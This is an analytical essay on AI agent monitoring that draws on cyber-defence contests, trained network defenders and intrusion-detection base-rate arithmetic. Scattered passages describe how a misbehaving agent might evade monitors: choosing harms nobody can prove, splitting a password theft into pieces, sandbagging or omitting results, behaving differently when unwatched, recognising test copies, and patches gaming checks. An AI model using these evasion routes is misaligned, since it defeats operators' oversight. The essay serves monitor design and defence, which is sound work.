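The side task of judging 13 static-analysis reports, eight valid and five invalid, was the part of the contest closest to monitoring. Each report named a file and a region of code and described a suspected flaw. A system could label a report correct or incorrect, or leave it unanswered. It could also change its answer later, but it lost some points and accuracy for doing so.

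This resembles deciding which of a detector's alerts to believe, and it is harder than telling flawed code from ordinary code. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that sort such alerts, points out that most harmless code is easy to dismiss, whereas a static analyser's false reports concern code that looked suspicious enough to flag. A test that uses ordinary harmless code will therefore overestimate how well a model can sort alerts.

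Teams differed in the evidence they required before answering.

| Team | Basis for an answer | Reports answered | Answered correctly | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | A matching proof | 8 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Trail of Bits | A matching proof | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fuzzing Brain | A matching proof, or a model's view that the report was valid | 7 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Theori | A match with its own list of suspected bugs | 7 | 5 | 4.9 |
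| Shellphish | A model's judgement | 12 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A model's judgement, or a matching proof if the model was unsure | 13 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Lacrosse | A model's judgement | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The records are slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write that Fuzzing Brain's answers were all correct, but they give its accuracy as 87.5 per cent, or seven out of eight. The figures for Theori and Shellphish also imply one more answer than the count shows. Perhaps each of the three teams changed an answer and the organisers counted the first version as a mistake.

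Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits answered only when they had a proof of vulnerability that seemed to match the report. Between them they gave nine of a possible 26 answers, and seven were right. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish used a language model to read the code and judge the reports. They answered almost every report and got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, respectively. Relying on the model's judgement earned more points because unanswered reports lost no points but earned none either.

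A system that labelled every report valid without reading it would have got eight of the 13 right, while the models got ten and nine. The sample is also very small. Someone flipping a coin would get at least nine right about 13 per cent of the time. For a system that gets ten right, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run accuracy runs from about 50 to 92 per cent. Any estimate of how often a system accepts a false report rests on only five cases, which were the same for all seven systems.

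The sample also had an unusually high share of valid reports, at 8 of 13 (62 per cent), whereas harmful actions by a deployed agent are likely to be rare. We can therefore learn very little from the results about how much either method would help an operator whose alerts are mostly false. The results are more useful for showing how the two methods fail.

### What a proof can and cannot settle

A proof of vulnerability can show that a report is valid with a single input that triggers the flaw. Showing that a report is false would require checking that no input triggers the flaw, and even a small program accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. The palindrome checker described earlier can receive about 10¹⁵⁴ different 64-byte messages. So Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had no way to label the five false reports incorrect and could only leave them unanswered.

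A failed search for a proof is stronger evidence against a report when the system is better at finding proofs. Suppose a system searches for a proof for each of the 13 reports and finds one for six of the eight valid ones, as Team Atlanta did. Two of the remaining seven reports (29 per cent) are valid, so a failed search is decent evidence against a report, but hardly enough to discard it. If the system finds a proof for only one valid report, as Trail of Bits did, seven of the remaining 12 (58 per cent) are valid, which is barely below the 62 per cent among all 13.

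Searches in the final sometimes failed even when the flaw was real. One flaw in systemd, which manages background services on Linux, caused a crash only the second time the program processed the input. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs only once, got no crash and discarded valid proofs. Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, was an arithmetic error that the most common checking tool doesn't detect. Several teams had included a different tool that would have stopped the program at the error, but Zhang and colleagues report that only Trail of Bits handled the case correctly.

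Proofs can also be misleading. Team Atlanta's two wrong answers came from matching proofs to false reports. Every proof the team submitted in the contest was correct, so the crashes were probably genuine but unrelated to the flaws the reports described. The system compared the location of a crash with the location in the report, a judgement that could be wrong even though the crash was easy to reproduce.

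A genuine crash may not matter to a project's maintainers, either. OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation that helped with the real flaws found in the contest, reports that some of them fell outside the affected project's threat model, the dangers its maintainers try to protect against. Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, is expected to stop with an error on some inputs. A harness counts such an error as a crash, and a system can reproduce it repeatedly, but the maintainers don't consider it a security flaw.

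Proofs produced by AI agents raise a newer problem. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, warns that an agent asked to prove a flaw may quietly change the target's configuration or use information that an attacker wouldn't have. The demonstration then works only under those conditions. In the contest, the organisers ran the proofs on their own copies of the target, so a system gained nothing by altering its copy. An operator who accepts proofs from an agent would need to do the same.

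### Patches that passed every check

The automatic checks were weaker for patches than for proofs. To measure how much weaker, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment after the contest in which they gave all 63 planted flaws to two patching agents. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The other was MultiRetrieval, a deliberately simple agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if the patch fails. Each agent received a working proof and the crash report for every flaw and had three runs, with up to three patches per run.

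Claude Code patched 53 of the flaws well enough to pass all the automatic checks, and MultiRetrieval patched 57. Two experts read these patches and rejected 20 of Claude Code's and 26 of MultiRetrieval's. Judged by the automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval fixed 90 per cent of the flaws, but the experts' review lowered that to 49 per cent.

Many of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, several flaws in PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, could cause an endless loop. The agents commonly added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The patch passed because the test input no longer made the program hang, but the mistake behind the loop remained. Such a limit might also cut off a long but legitimate document.

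In other cases the patch removed the flaw but changed how the program behaved. One involved a library that unpacks compressed archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and an attacker can make a link point outside the folder where the archive is being unpacked. A correct patch checks where each link leads without changing the link. One agent's patch instead rewrote relative links, such as "the file next to this one", as full addresses on that computer. The patch stopped the attack and passed the tests, but if someone unpacked an archive and then moved the folder, its links would still point to the old location.

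The share of the finalists' own patches that were correct ranged from 23 to 100 per cent by team. Across all seven teams, 99 of the 202 patches that counted were correct. All of Shellphish's patches were correct, but there were only 11. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably caught some bad ones, but Zhang and colleagues think the particular flaws it patched may also explain the result. The more accurate teams generally tested patches against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or asked a model to criticise the patch. About a sixth of Team Atlanta's patches and a fifth of Trail of Bits' were still wrong.

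Competition between teams added a check that a single developer wouldn't have. According to a competitor's summary of the rules (lkmidas, 2025), the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs for the same flaw. A patch that blocked only its own team's input could therefore fail if a rival had found another way to trigger the flaw. This idea is useful for checking an agent's work, because the tests come from someone who hasn't seen the solution and has a reason to break it.

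Patching has improved since the final. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta, the winners, tested ten combinations of newer models and coding agents on 63 crashes from the contest. The best combination correctly patched about 71 per cent of them, according to Vaughan's *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026), compared with 52 per cent for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. Three agents used together did better still.

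A patch can still pass a check without being correct. PatchBench, a benchmark that Shen, Li and colleagues released in September 2026, compares patches tested only against a proof with patches that also undergo stricter checks. Testing against the proof alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average, according to Vaughan (2026), in *PatchBench*. *PatchBench* also found that agents often reproduce the developers' original patch from memory. A memorised patch may well be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new flaw.

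### Systems that stopped working

Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 per cent more points than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether systems kept running. The final had seven phases, each with its own set of tasks. Trail of Bits was competitive early on but scored little after the third phase, and Theori's scoring dropped after the fourth. Lacrosse scored almost nothing after the early phases. Team Atlanta scored in all seven and built most of its lead after the second, when its rivals were failing.

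A lack of disk space probably caused the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori. Wireshark came with 47 harnesses, each about 21 gigabytes once built. Together they needed about a terabyte, enough to crash a system that didn't manage its storage carefully. Trail of Bits had rebuilt its system almost from scratch for the final, partly to make it more reliable and robust to errors, according to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Its system kept producing proofs, more than 1,200 of them, but all for the same flaw.

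The diagnoses are uncertain because teams chose which records to send to the organisers. Some failures were also hard to see from outside. Team Atlanta's system did no useful work on any of the tasks from Apache POI, which contained seven of the 63 planted flaws. It still sent the organisers the regular signals designed to report its health, which misleadingly indicated that it was running normally. The 2016 final had already shown that a machine can be powered on and busy without doing its job.

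Smaller faults also badly hurt other teams. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs, 70.1 points, but only 14.2 points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly and spent only about $2,900 of the $50,000 available.

The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to which methods work best. Theori lost second place because of its accuracy, but either team would probably have scored much higher if its system had kept running, and nobody knows which would then have been ahead. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. Team Atlanta says it mainly felt relief at winning, and that its greatest challenge was balancing new ideas with stability.

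Running out of disk space is a more serious problem for a monitor than for a contestant, because agents could go on working without supervision, whereas the finalists stopped earning points. Supervision may also matter most when the workload is heaviest. Tests on typical workloads would not have revealed the Wireshark problem, so it would be sensible to include a few tasks much larger than any the operator expects.

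### Which harmful actions could be proved

An agent monitor could also use proofs, if "proof" means a record or test that others can check and that shows the agent broke a definite rule. Suppose an operator tells an agent to change files in only one folder. If the agent changes files elsewhere, comparing the disk before and after the task would prove it. The operator could also leave a fake password where the agent has no reason to look. Any attempt to log in with it would prove that someone took it, and the access records may show that it was the agent.

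Harmful code is the kind of agent misbehaviour most similar to what the contest covered. If an agent has hidden a back door in a program, a reviewer can prove it by finding the input that triggers it. If the agent has made a program recognise the test questions and return stored answers, running the program on new questions will expose this. In both cases the monitor could attach a demonstration to its alert, so nobody would have to rely on the monitor's judgement.

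Part of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face could also have been proved. A list of the computers that the models had permission to reach, together with a reliable record of their connections, would have shown that they went beyond the list, without anyone having to decide whether a particular command looked like an attack. But someone has to write the list correctly before the task starts. A rule that is too narrow will produce proofs of violations that nobody minds, like the harmless errors in Apache POI.

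An agent's actions are harder to replay than a crash. A command may depend on a website that has since changed or a database that other people are using, and the agent may act differently on a second attempt. In these cases, the operator would need a complete record made at the time and stored where the agent can't alter it.

Other harmful actions could not be proved this way, because the same action can be acceptable or harmful depending on why the agent took it. An agent might write the patch that put a limit on an endless loop because it misunderstood the flaw, or because it wanted to leave the program vulnerable. Two experts reading the code could establish that the patch was wrong, which is enough to reject it, but they could not tell from the code alone whether it was safe to give the agent more work.

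The agent's written reasoning might help, if it accurately reflects how the agent reached its decision. An operator could also run the agent many times on copies of the same task and see whether it makes this mistake more often when nobody appears to be checking. A clear difference would be strong evidence of a problem with the agent, but it wouldn't show that any particular patch was deliberate. A clever agent might also recognise the copies as tests.

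Some harm leaves even less evidence to examine. An agent could put less effort into a research task than it is capable of, or leave an inconvenient result out of a summary. A reviewer can prove the omission only by finding the result in another record, if one exists. Whether the result was important enough to include is again a matter of judgement.

A monitor could reasonably stop an agent automatically when it has a proof and send less certain alerts to a reviewer. The danger is treating alerts without proof as false. Trail of Bits' system confirmed one of eight valid reports, and a reviewer who dismissed the others for lack of a proof would have dismissed seven real flaws. This error could be worse with agents than with software flaws, because an agent that wanted to cause harm, and knew that only proven violations had consequences, would have a reason to choose actions that nobody could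 prove were wrong.

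## Trained network defenders and attackers they had not met

The CAGE challenges use simulation to test machines that watch a network for intruders and respond to them. Neither DARPA contest produced much evidence about such machines. TTCP, a defence research partnership of five countries, has run four of the challenges since 2021, using a simulator called CybORG. Entrants submit a defender, a program that receives alerts from a simulated network and responds while a scripted attacker tries to spread through it. These defenders differ from both cyber reasoning systems and intrusion detectors, because the simulator raises the alerts and the defender only decides how to respond.

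Most entrants trained their defenders with reinforcement learning. A defender plays through many thousands of simulated attacks, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards choices that scored well. It therefore learns about attackers only from the ones it trained against.

### One step of the simulation

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, which sets out the rules of the 2024 challenge, describes a military network divided into zones, each with one to six servers and three to ten user computers. Five defenders protect the network together over 500 steps. At each step, a defender receives a list of connections and processes that look malicious, the state of the firewalls, and short messages from some of the other defenders. It can then block traffic to another zone (one step), examine a computer more closely (two), set up a decoy service (two), kill suspicious processes (three), or restore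 a computer to a clean state (five).

Simulated users work on the same network, and each of their actions has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alert. Ten busy users therefore cause about one false alert every ten steps. An attacker's fast scan of a computer raises an alert 75 per cent of the time and a slower scan 25 per cent. Decoys provide much better evidence, because users never connect to them.

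The defenders start with zero points and lose some whenever users cannot work or the attacker disrupts a service. They usually lose one point for a failed task, but ten if it fails in the zone running the current mission, the same penalty as for a successful disruption there. Restoring a healthy computer at the wrong moment can therefore lose them as many points as missing an attack.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, checked how informative the alerts are. They marked a computer as suspect after an alert and kept the mark until a defender cleaned the computer. With each computer at each step counted as one event, the base rate of compromise was about 21 per cent. The marks had a detection rate of 52 per cent and a precision of 28.5 per cent, which implies a false-positive rate of about 34 per cent. A defender that acted on every mark would mostly interrupt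 innocent users.

### Defenders that identified the attacker

The second challenge, in 2022, used a fixed network of 13 computers and two active attackers. One, called B-line, had a map of the network and went straight for the main server. The other, Meander, explored each part of the network before moving on. A third script did nothing, to test whether defenders would leave a healthy network alone. At each step, the defender lost 0.1 points for each extra user computer the attacker fully controlled and one point for each server it fully controlled. The defender also lost one point for restoring a computer and ten if the attacker disrupted the main server.

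TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* lists CardiffUni as the winner. The team's system contained two specialists, each trained against one attacker, and a selector that chose between them. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, write that the selector in such systems works out which attacker is present. The winner of the first challenge had used a similar design. Both winners therefore relied on recognising a scripted attacker, and the contest rewarded this because they would never face any attackers but the scripted ones.

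CardiffUni scored −54.6 over all the test games, where zero is perfect and doing nothing scores −3,112. The runner-up, described in *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), chose each action by a vote among 37 trained models, without trying to identify the attacker, and scored −57.1. The organisers' baseline, a single model trained by a standard method, scored −95.5.

The fourth challenge scored all entries against one standard attacker, which chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities. Two defenders from that challenge are now the usual points of comparison because their code is public. KEEP, which represents the network as a graph of connected machines, scored −193.7 and came fifth of 14. The top entry scored −113.8. H-MARL Expert uses hand-written rules to choose between policies trained for different parts of the job. Its developers released it after the challenge,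 and it scored −129.5. Rice and colleagues put the score for doing nothing at −6,593.

KEEP restored about 77 computers per episode, and H-MARL Expert restored about 37. The attacker was present on only 46 per cent of the computers KEEP restored just before the restoration finished, so about 42 restorations per episode were needless. Random choice would have achieved 19 per cent. When process removals are counted as well as restorations, about a third of KEEP's interventions targeted a compromised computer, compared with three-quarters for H-MARL Expert on a slightly stricter measure.

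### Slower attackers, worse results

Wolk and colleagues made a small change to Meander. The original never returned to a computer it had already taken over, even if the defender had since cleaned it. The new version picked targets at random, including computers it already controlled, and so wasted many of its turns. Simple defenders, including one that did nothing, lost fewer points against it. But five of the six trained defenders lost between 11 and 65 per cent more, probably because they had never faced an attacker that tried to retake computers it had lost. The sixth improved, although it had been by far the weakest. The losses were small in absolute terms, with the runner-up's score falling from −19.5 to −26.8, while the defender that did nothing scored −794.

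King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made an even simpler change that hurt the winner far more. They slowed both attackers by giving them a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing on each turn. In the worst case, CardiffUni's score fell by 1,982 per cent, to roughly 21 times its usual loss, because its selector misclassified the slow Meander as B-line and chose the wrong specialist. King and colleagues had also trained a graph-based defender against both original attackers. Compared with its results against the originals, it did about as well against the slow Meander and lost half as many points to the slow B-line.

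In other experiments, researchers withheld one attacker from training completely. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports a score of −15.9 for a defender trained on Meander and tested on B-line, and −20.8 for the reverse, with almost three times as much variation between games. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the team that won the first challenge, similarly reports that training against the efficient, predictable B-line produced a worse all-round defender than training against Meander. Rewarding the B-line specialist for exploring unfamiliar situations improved it substantially, even against B-line itself.

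Training against more than one attacker also helped King and colleagues' defender. A version trained against both attackers did slightly better against Meander than one trained only against Meander.

### Stronger and tailored attackers

An unfamiliar attacker isn't necessarily harder to defend against. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight alternative attack scripts, and it lost fewer points to seven of them than to the standard attacker. They also wrote a more destructive script, called Wrecker, which takes full control of computers faster and keeps returning to those it already holds. Against Wrecker, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, so both lost about six times as many points.

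Part of that loss reflects a more damaging attacker. But judging by the figures Rice and colleagues give, a hand-written rule that could see exactly which computers were compromised would have scored about −275 against Wrecker, so most of the damage was avoidable in principle. Three runs of further training against Wrecker recovered, on average, only between 26 and 109 of the 928 points KEEP had lost when the attacker changed. Letting a simple supervising rule with perfect information order extra restorations recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

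*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained a separate attacker against each defender. A small language model read a summary of earlier attacks and proposed a strategy, which a second model turned into a program. The program attacked the defender for a whole episode, and the results were used to train the first model further. The attacker had no access to the defender's internal workings. The training settings imply about 2,400 trial programs for each defender.

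| Defender | Standard attacker | Language model before training | Language model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based (KEEP, retrained) | −202 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, first version | −133 | −598 | −850 |
| H-MARL, second version | −941 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| Five independently trained defenders | −171 | −436 | −1,717 |

On average, the trained attackers increased the defenders' losses by 628 per cent. The graph-based defender had the largest percentage increase, although a similar design had performed well against slowed attackers in the earlier challenge. How well a defender withstands small accidental changes therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how well it withstands an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

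The loss also depends on how the attacker adapts. When Masukawa and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train attackers to choose one action at a time, the average loss rose by only 36 per cent. They suggest training defenders against their stronger attackers but have not yet done so.

### Language models as defenders

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared a team of five GPT-4o-mini defenders with a retrained KEEP team on the 2024 network. Across several attackers, the language models scored worse, averaging −2,547 against KEEP's −493, although they might be expected to handle unfamiliar attackers better because their training text covers many kinds of attack and they need no training on a particular script. They also took about 104 times as long, 4,705 seconds against 45. Neither team's score varied much between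 attackers, but each result came from only two episodes.

The two kinds of defender made different choices. In a mixed team, the best-scoring language model, o3-mini, mostly set up decoys and examined computers. It avoided restoring computers, perhaps because it had been told that this disrupts users. No one measured what share of its interventions were unnecessary, so it can't be compared with KEEP on that measure. Avoiding disruptive actions did not necessarily protect users, because they also lose service when an attacker stays on the network. The GPT-4o-mini team scored worse than having no defenders against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services.

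The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage in several ways. Castro and colleagues deliberately didn't tell them how the simulation was scored, whereas KEEP had trained on that score. They also gave the models no option to wait while an earlier action was still running. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any command sent during that time. In one episode, about a fifth of o3-mini's decisions fell into a group in which it typically ordered a new analysis while a decoy was still being set up. The models were small even by the standards of early 2025, so the gap in scores is weak evidence about current models.

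There is some evidence that language models adapt better, but it comes from tests of attackers. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained attack programs on five versions of a network that differed only in their internet addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Language models without this training succeeded most often, though they needed more computing power and sometimes got stuck repeating themselves. Nobody has run an equally careful test on language-model defenders.

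### Tuning a monitor on known misbehaviour

An operator who tunes an agent monitor on past incidents is in much the same position as the CAGE entrants. If those incidents include agents that deleted failing tests and agents that copied passwords, the monitor could score almost perfectly on new examples of both and still miss an agent that copies a password in four pieces over an afternoon of ordinary work. The results with slowed attackers suggest that even a simple variation like this can cause a monitor to fail.

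A better test would leave out whole categories of misbehaviour during tuning and measure the detection rate on those. It would also include clumsy or slow versions of familiar incidents. The operator should report the results by category, because a good average could hide one that the monitor misses completely.

CardiffUni's failure is also a warning about monitors that guess the type of misbehaviour and then run only the matching check, because if the guess is wrong, the right check never runs. Running every check and raising an alert when any of them finds something would avoid this, but it would take more computation and probably produce more false alerts.

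The Wrecker results suggest that better information may help more than extra tuning. No real monitor will have the supervising rule's perfect information, but an operator can often record more of what an agent does, such as every file it opens and every connection it makes. Decoys also provide information, and they don't depend on recognising a particular style of attack. However, in a second simulator, one of Masukawa and colleagues' attackers learned to abandon targets after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys.

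The tailored attackers could fail hundreds of times against a defender that never changed. A deployed agent may not have that advantage, because an operator who catches it once can investigate and stop it. But an agent could get that much practice if its developer trained it in an environment where the same monitor affected its reward.

### What a simulated score leaves out

Small details of the simulator can determine which defender looks better. The 2024 simulator deducts one point for each restore command, even one it discards because the defender is busy. The published penalty tables don't list this deduction. Rice and colleagues found that these deductions accounted for 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from H-MARL Expert in their tests.

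They had nearly been misled themselves. Their supervising rule, which ordered restorations only on compromised computers, at first scored 333 points below KEEP. It was sending about 400 commands per episode, but only 74 ran. When they made it wait until the defender was free, the actions on the network were exactly the same, but the deficit shrank to about six points, too small to distinguish from chance.

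Chance also affects the scores. KEEP chooses partly at random, so its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about six points. That is larger than the gap of less than five points between the top two entries in the 2024 challenge.

The scoring also covers only some kinds of harm. Castro and colleagues note that it mainly penalises lost service, while many real intruders steal data without interrupting service. An AI agent could likewise copy confidential files without interrupting service. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that chooses responses on a working company network, so there are no field results to compare with the simulated ones.

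Attacks are also far more common in the simulation than they are likely to be among an AI agent's actions. In the 2024 challenge, the attacker always has a foothold somewhere and occupies about a fifth of the defended computers at any moment. The 2022 games with an attacker that did nothing came closest to a quiet network, and almost every defender got a perfect score in them. But those games lasted at most 100 steps, and a defender could kill processes or set up decoys without losing points, so a perfect score shows only that the defender never restored a healthy computer.

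## Intrusion detection and the arithmetic of rare attacks

Attacks are much rarer on a working network than in the CAGE simulations, and a detector's precision falls as attacks become rarer. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

### Precision from three numbers

Let π be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* events, π*N* are harmful, and the detector flags π*dN* of those. The other (1 − π)*N* are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)*fN* of them. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

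precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

For the hypothetical detector in the earlier table, the formula gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent, which matches the count there.

The ratio of real alerts to false ones is simpler still:

real alerts / false alerts = π / (1 − π) × *d* / *f*

When harmful events are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so half of the alerts are real if *f* is about equal to π*d*. If one event in 100,000 is harmful, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 has a false-positive rate at least 100 times too high for half of its alerts to be real.

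### Axelsson's small network

The best-known application of this formula to intrusion detectors is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which begins with a medical example. A test is 99 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

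Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. That makes 20 records in a million, or a base rate of 0.00002. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is:

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

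Even a detector that catches every intrusion must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000 for two in three of its alerts to be real. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, and at that rate the detector raises about one false alert a day. The first version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), misprints the two-in-three figure as 0.66 per cent.

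Lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 per cent reduces precision only to 58 per cent. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alerts a day and reduces precision to about 2 per cent. When attacks are this rare, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does.

Silence from the detector tells the operator very little, since 99.998 per cent of events are harmless anyway at this base rate.

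Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. A few came close to meeting it. Others had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alerts would be real. Even the good results may have made the detectors look better than they were. Axelsson suspected that the organisers of one large test, run for DARPA on simulated traffic, had introduced new attacks for the final evaluation but kept the harmless background traffic much the same.

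### Objections to the example

The dispute is over the numbers that go into the formula, not the formula itself. Axelsson called his basic probabilities subjective and hoped that later researchers would measure them. He treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect, though he knew they weren't. He believed that a security officer would soon ignore a detector if half its alerts were false, but for evidence he had to rely on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

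What counts as one event is harder to settle, and Axelsson admitted that he had partly avoided the question by fixing the unit at ten records. An intruder who uses a stolen password for a week leaves traces in many more records, and a detector that reads the whole week has more evidence. Suppose a detector on his imaginary site classified each user's activity once a day. With 24 users, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would produce about one false alert every four days, which is manageable. The figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore applies to his ten-record events and isn't a general standard for detectors.

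### How many alerts come from real attacks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility and found that about 0.01 per cent of alerts had any connection to a successful attack. A recent survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cites this figure and argues that Axelsson's constraint still holds.

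Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitoring tool raised 14,429,534 alerts. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 of them, about 0.008 per cent, to attacks that had compromised a system or caused damage.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
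| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts came from just three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from a single one. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert. Two minutes later, the intruder began using the server to scan other computers and try logins on them, and more than a thousand alerts followed. A quieter intruder might have raised almost none. Without that attack, only 13 of the 14.4 million alerts would have come from attacks, or about one in 1.1 million, so the 0.01 per cent figure depends heavily on one intruder's behaviour.

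The share of alerts that are real also depends on whether failed attempts count. If they do, 27 per cent of the alerts were real, roughly 3,500 times as many as when they are excluded. Failed attempts are genuine attacks that the system correctly detected, but they may not need anyone's attention, and the centre already blocked many of them automatically. The unknown alerts may include attacks that nobody has discovered. Four of the 11 successful attacks recorded between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alerts.

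A second measurement comes from a commercial security operations centre. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examined about 30 million alerts from two of the centre's customers, a large educational institution and an IT company, over 390 days. The centre reported 42 incidents, about one for every 700,000 alerts. It counted an event as an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded. The alert total includes alerts from rules that the centre had switched off as too noisy, so its analysts would have seen fewer. A minority of the rules produced most of the alerts, and the paper found that the rules' designers could have made many of the noisy ones more specific, so a detector's false-positive rate depends partly on how well its rules are written.

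Both studies measured something close to precision. Neither counted all the harmless traffic that raised no alert, so the base rate of attacks in the traffic is unknown, but it must be lower than the rate among alerts. For a person or program screening the alerts, however, the base rate is the share of alerts that matter, perhaps one in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent.

### Ten harmful actions in ten million

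The same arithmetic applies to agent monitors, but there are no comparable field measurements, so this example is invented. An operator's agents take 10 million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor detects 80 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones.

The monitor flags eight of the harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,250 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one harmless action in 1.25 million.

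A more practical approach is to check the alerts again. Suppose a second monitor checks only the actions the first one flagged, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it flags 7.2 of the eight harmful actions and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.08 per cent to about 7 per cent. A third monitor with the same rates and independent errors would raise it to 87 per cent.

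| Checks that must all flag an action | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.0 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Two | 7.2 of 10 | 100 | 6.7% |
| Three | 6.5 of 10 | 1 | 87% |

The later checks can use more time and resources on each case because they handle so few. In this example, the second monitor reads only one action in 1,000. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system inside the company. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, come first. A model then reviews activity, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally people respond.

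Each added check also discards some real cases, and no later check can recover an action that the first one missed. An operator who cares more about misses could raise an alert when either of two monitors flags an action. If both monitors read everything and their errors are independent, the detection rate rises to 98 per cent, but false alerts rise to about 110,000 a day.

### When two monitors make the same mistake

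The 7 per cent figure assumes that the second monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions it receives. The true rate may be higher, because the second monitor receives only the 10,000 actions out of ten million that the first rated most suspicious, and it may rate them suspicious for the same reasons. For example, an agent might delete a folder called "backups" because a colleague of the operator asked for this in a meeting. Neither monitor has a record of the meeting, so both flag the deletion.

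A very small correlation between the two monitors' false alerts is enough to undo the benefit. In the next table, only this correlation changes, and each monitor's error rates stay the same. A correlation of 0 means that the false alerts are independent.

| Correlation | False alerts left after both checks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.7% |
| 0.01 | 414 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 3,245 | 0.2% |

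A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, means here that the second monitor wrongly confirms about a third of the first one's false alerts instead of one in 100. The effect is this large because rare errors should almost never coincide by chance.

Language models' errors appear to be much more strongly related than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on nine models that answered the same set of about 1,000 questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that a panel of *k* is worth:

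*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

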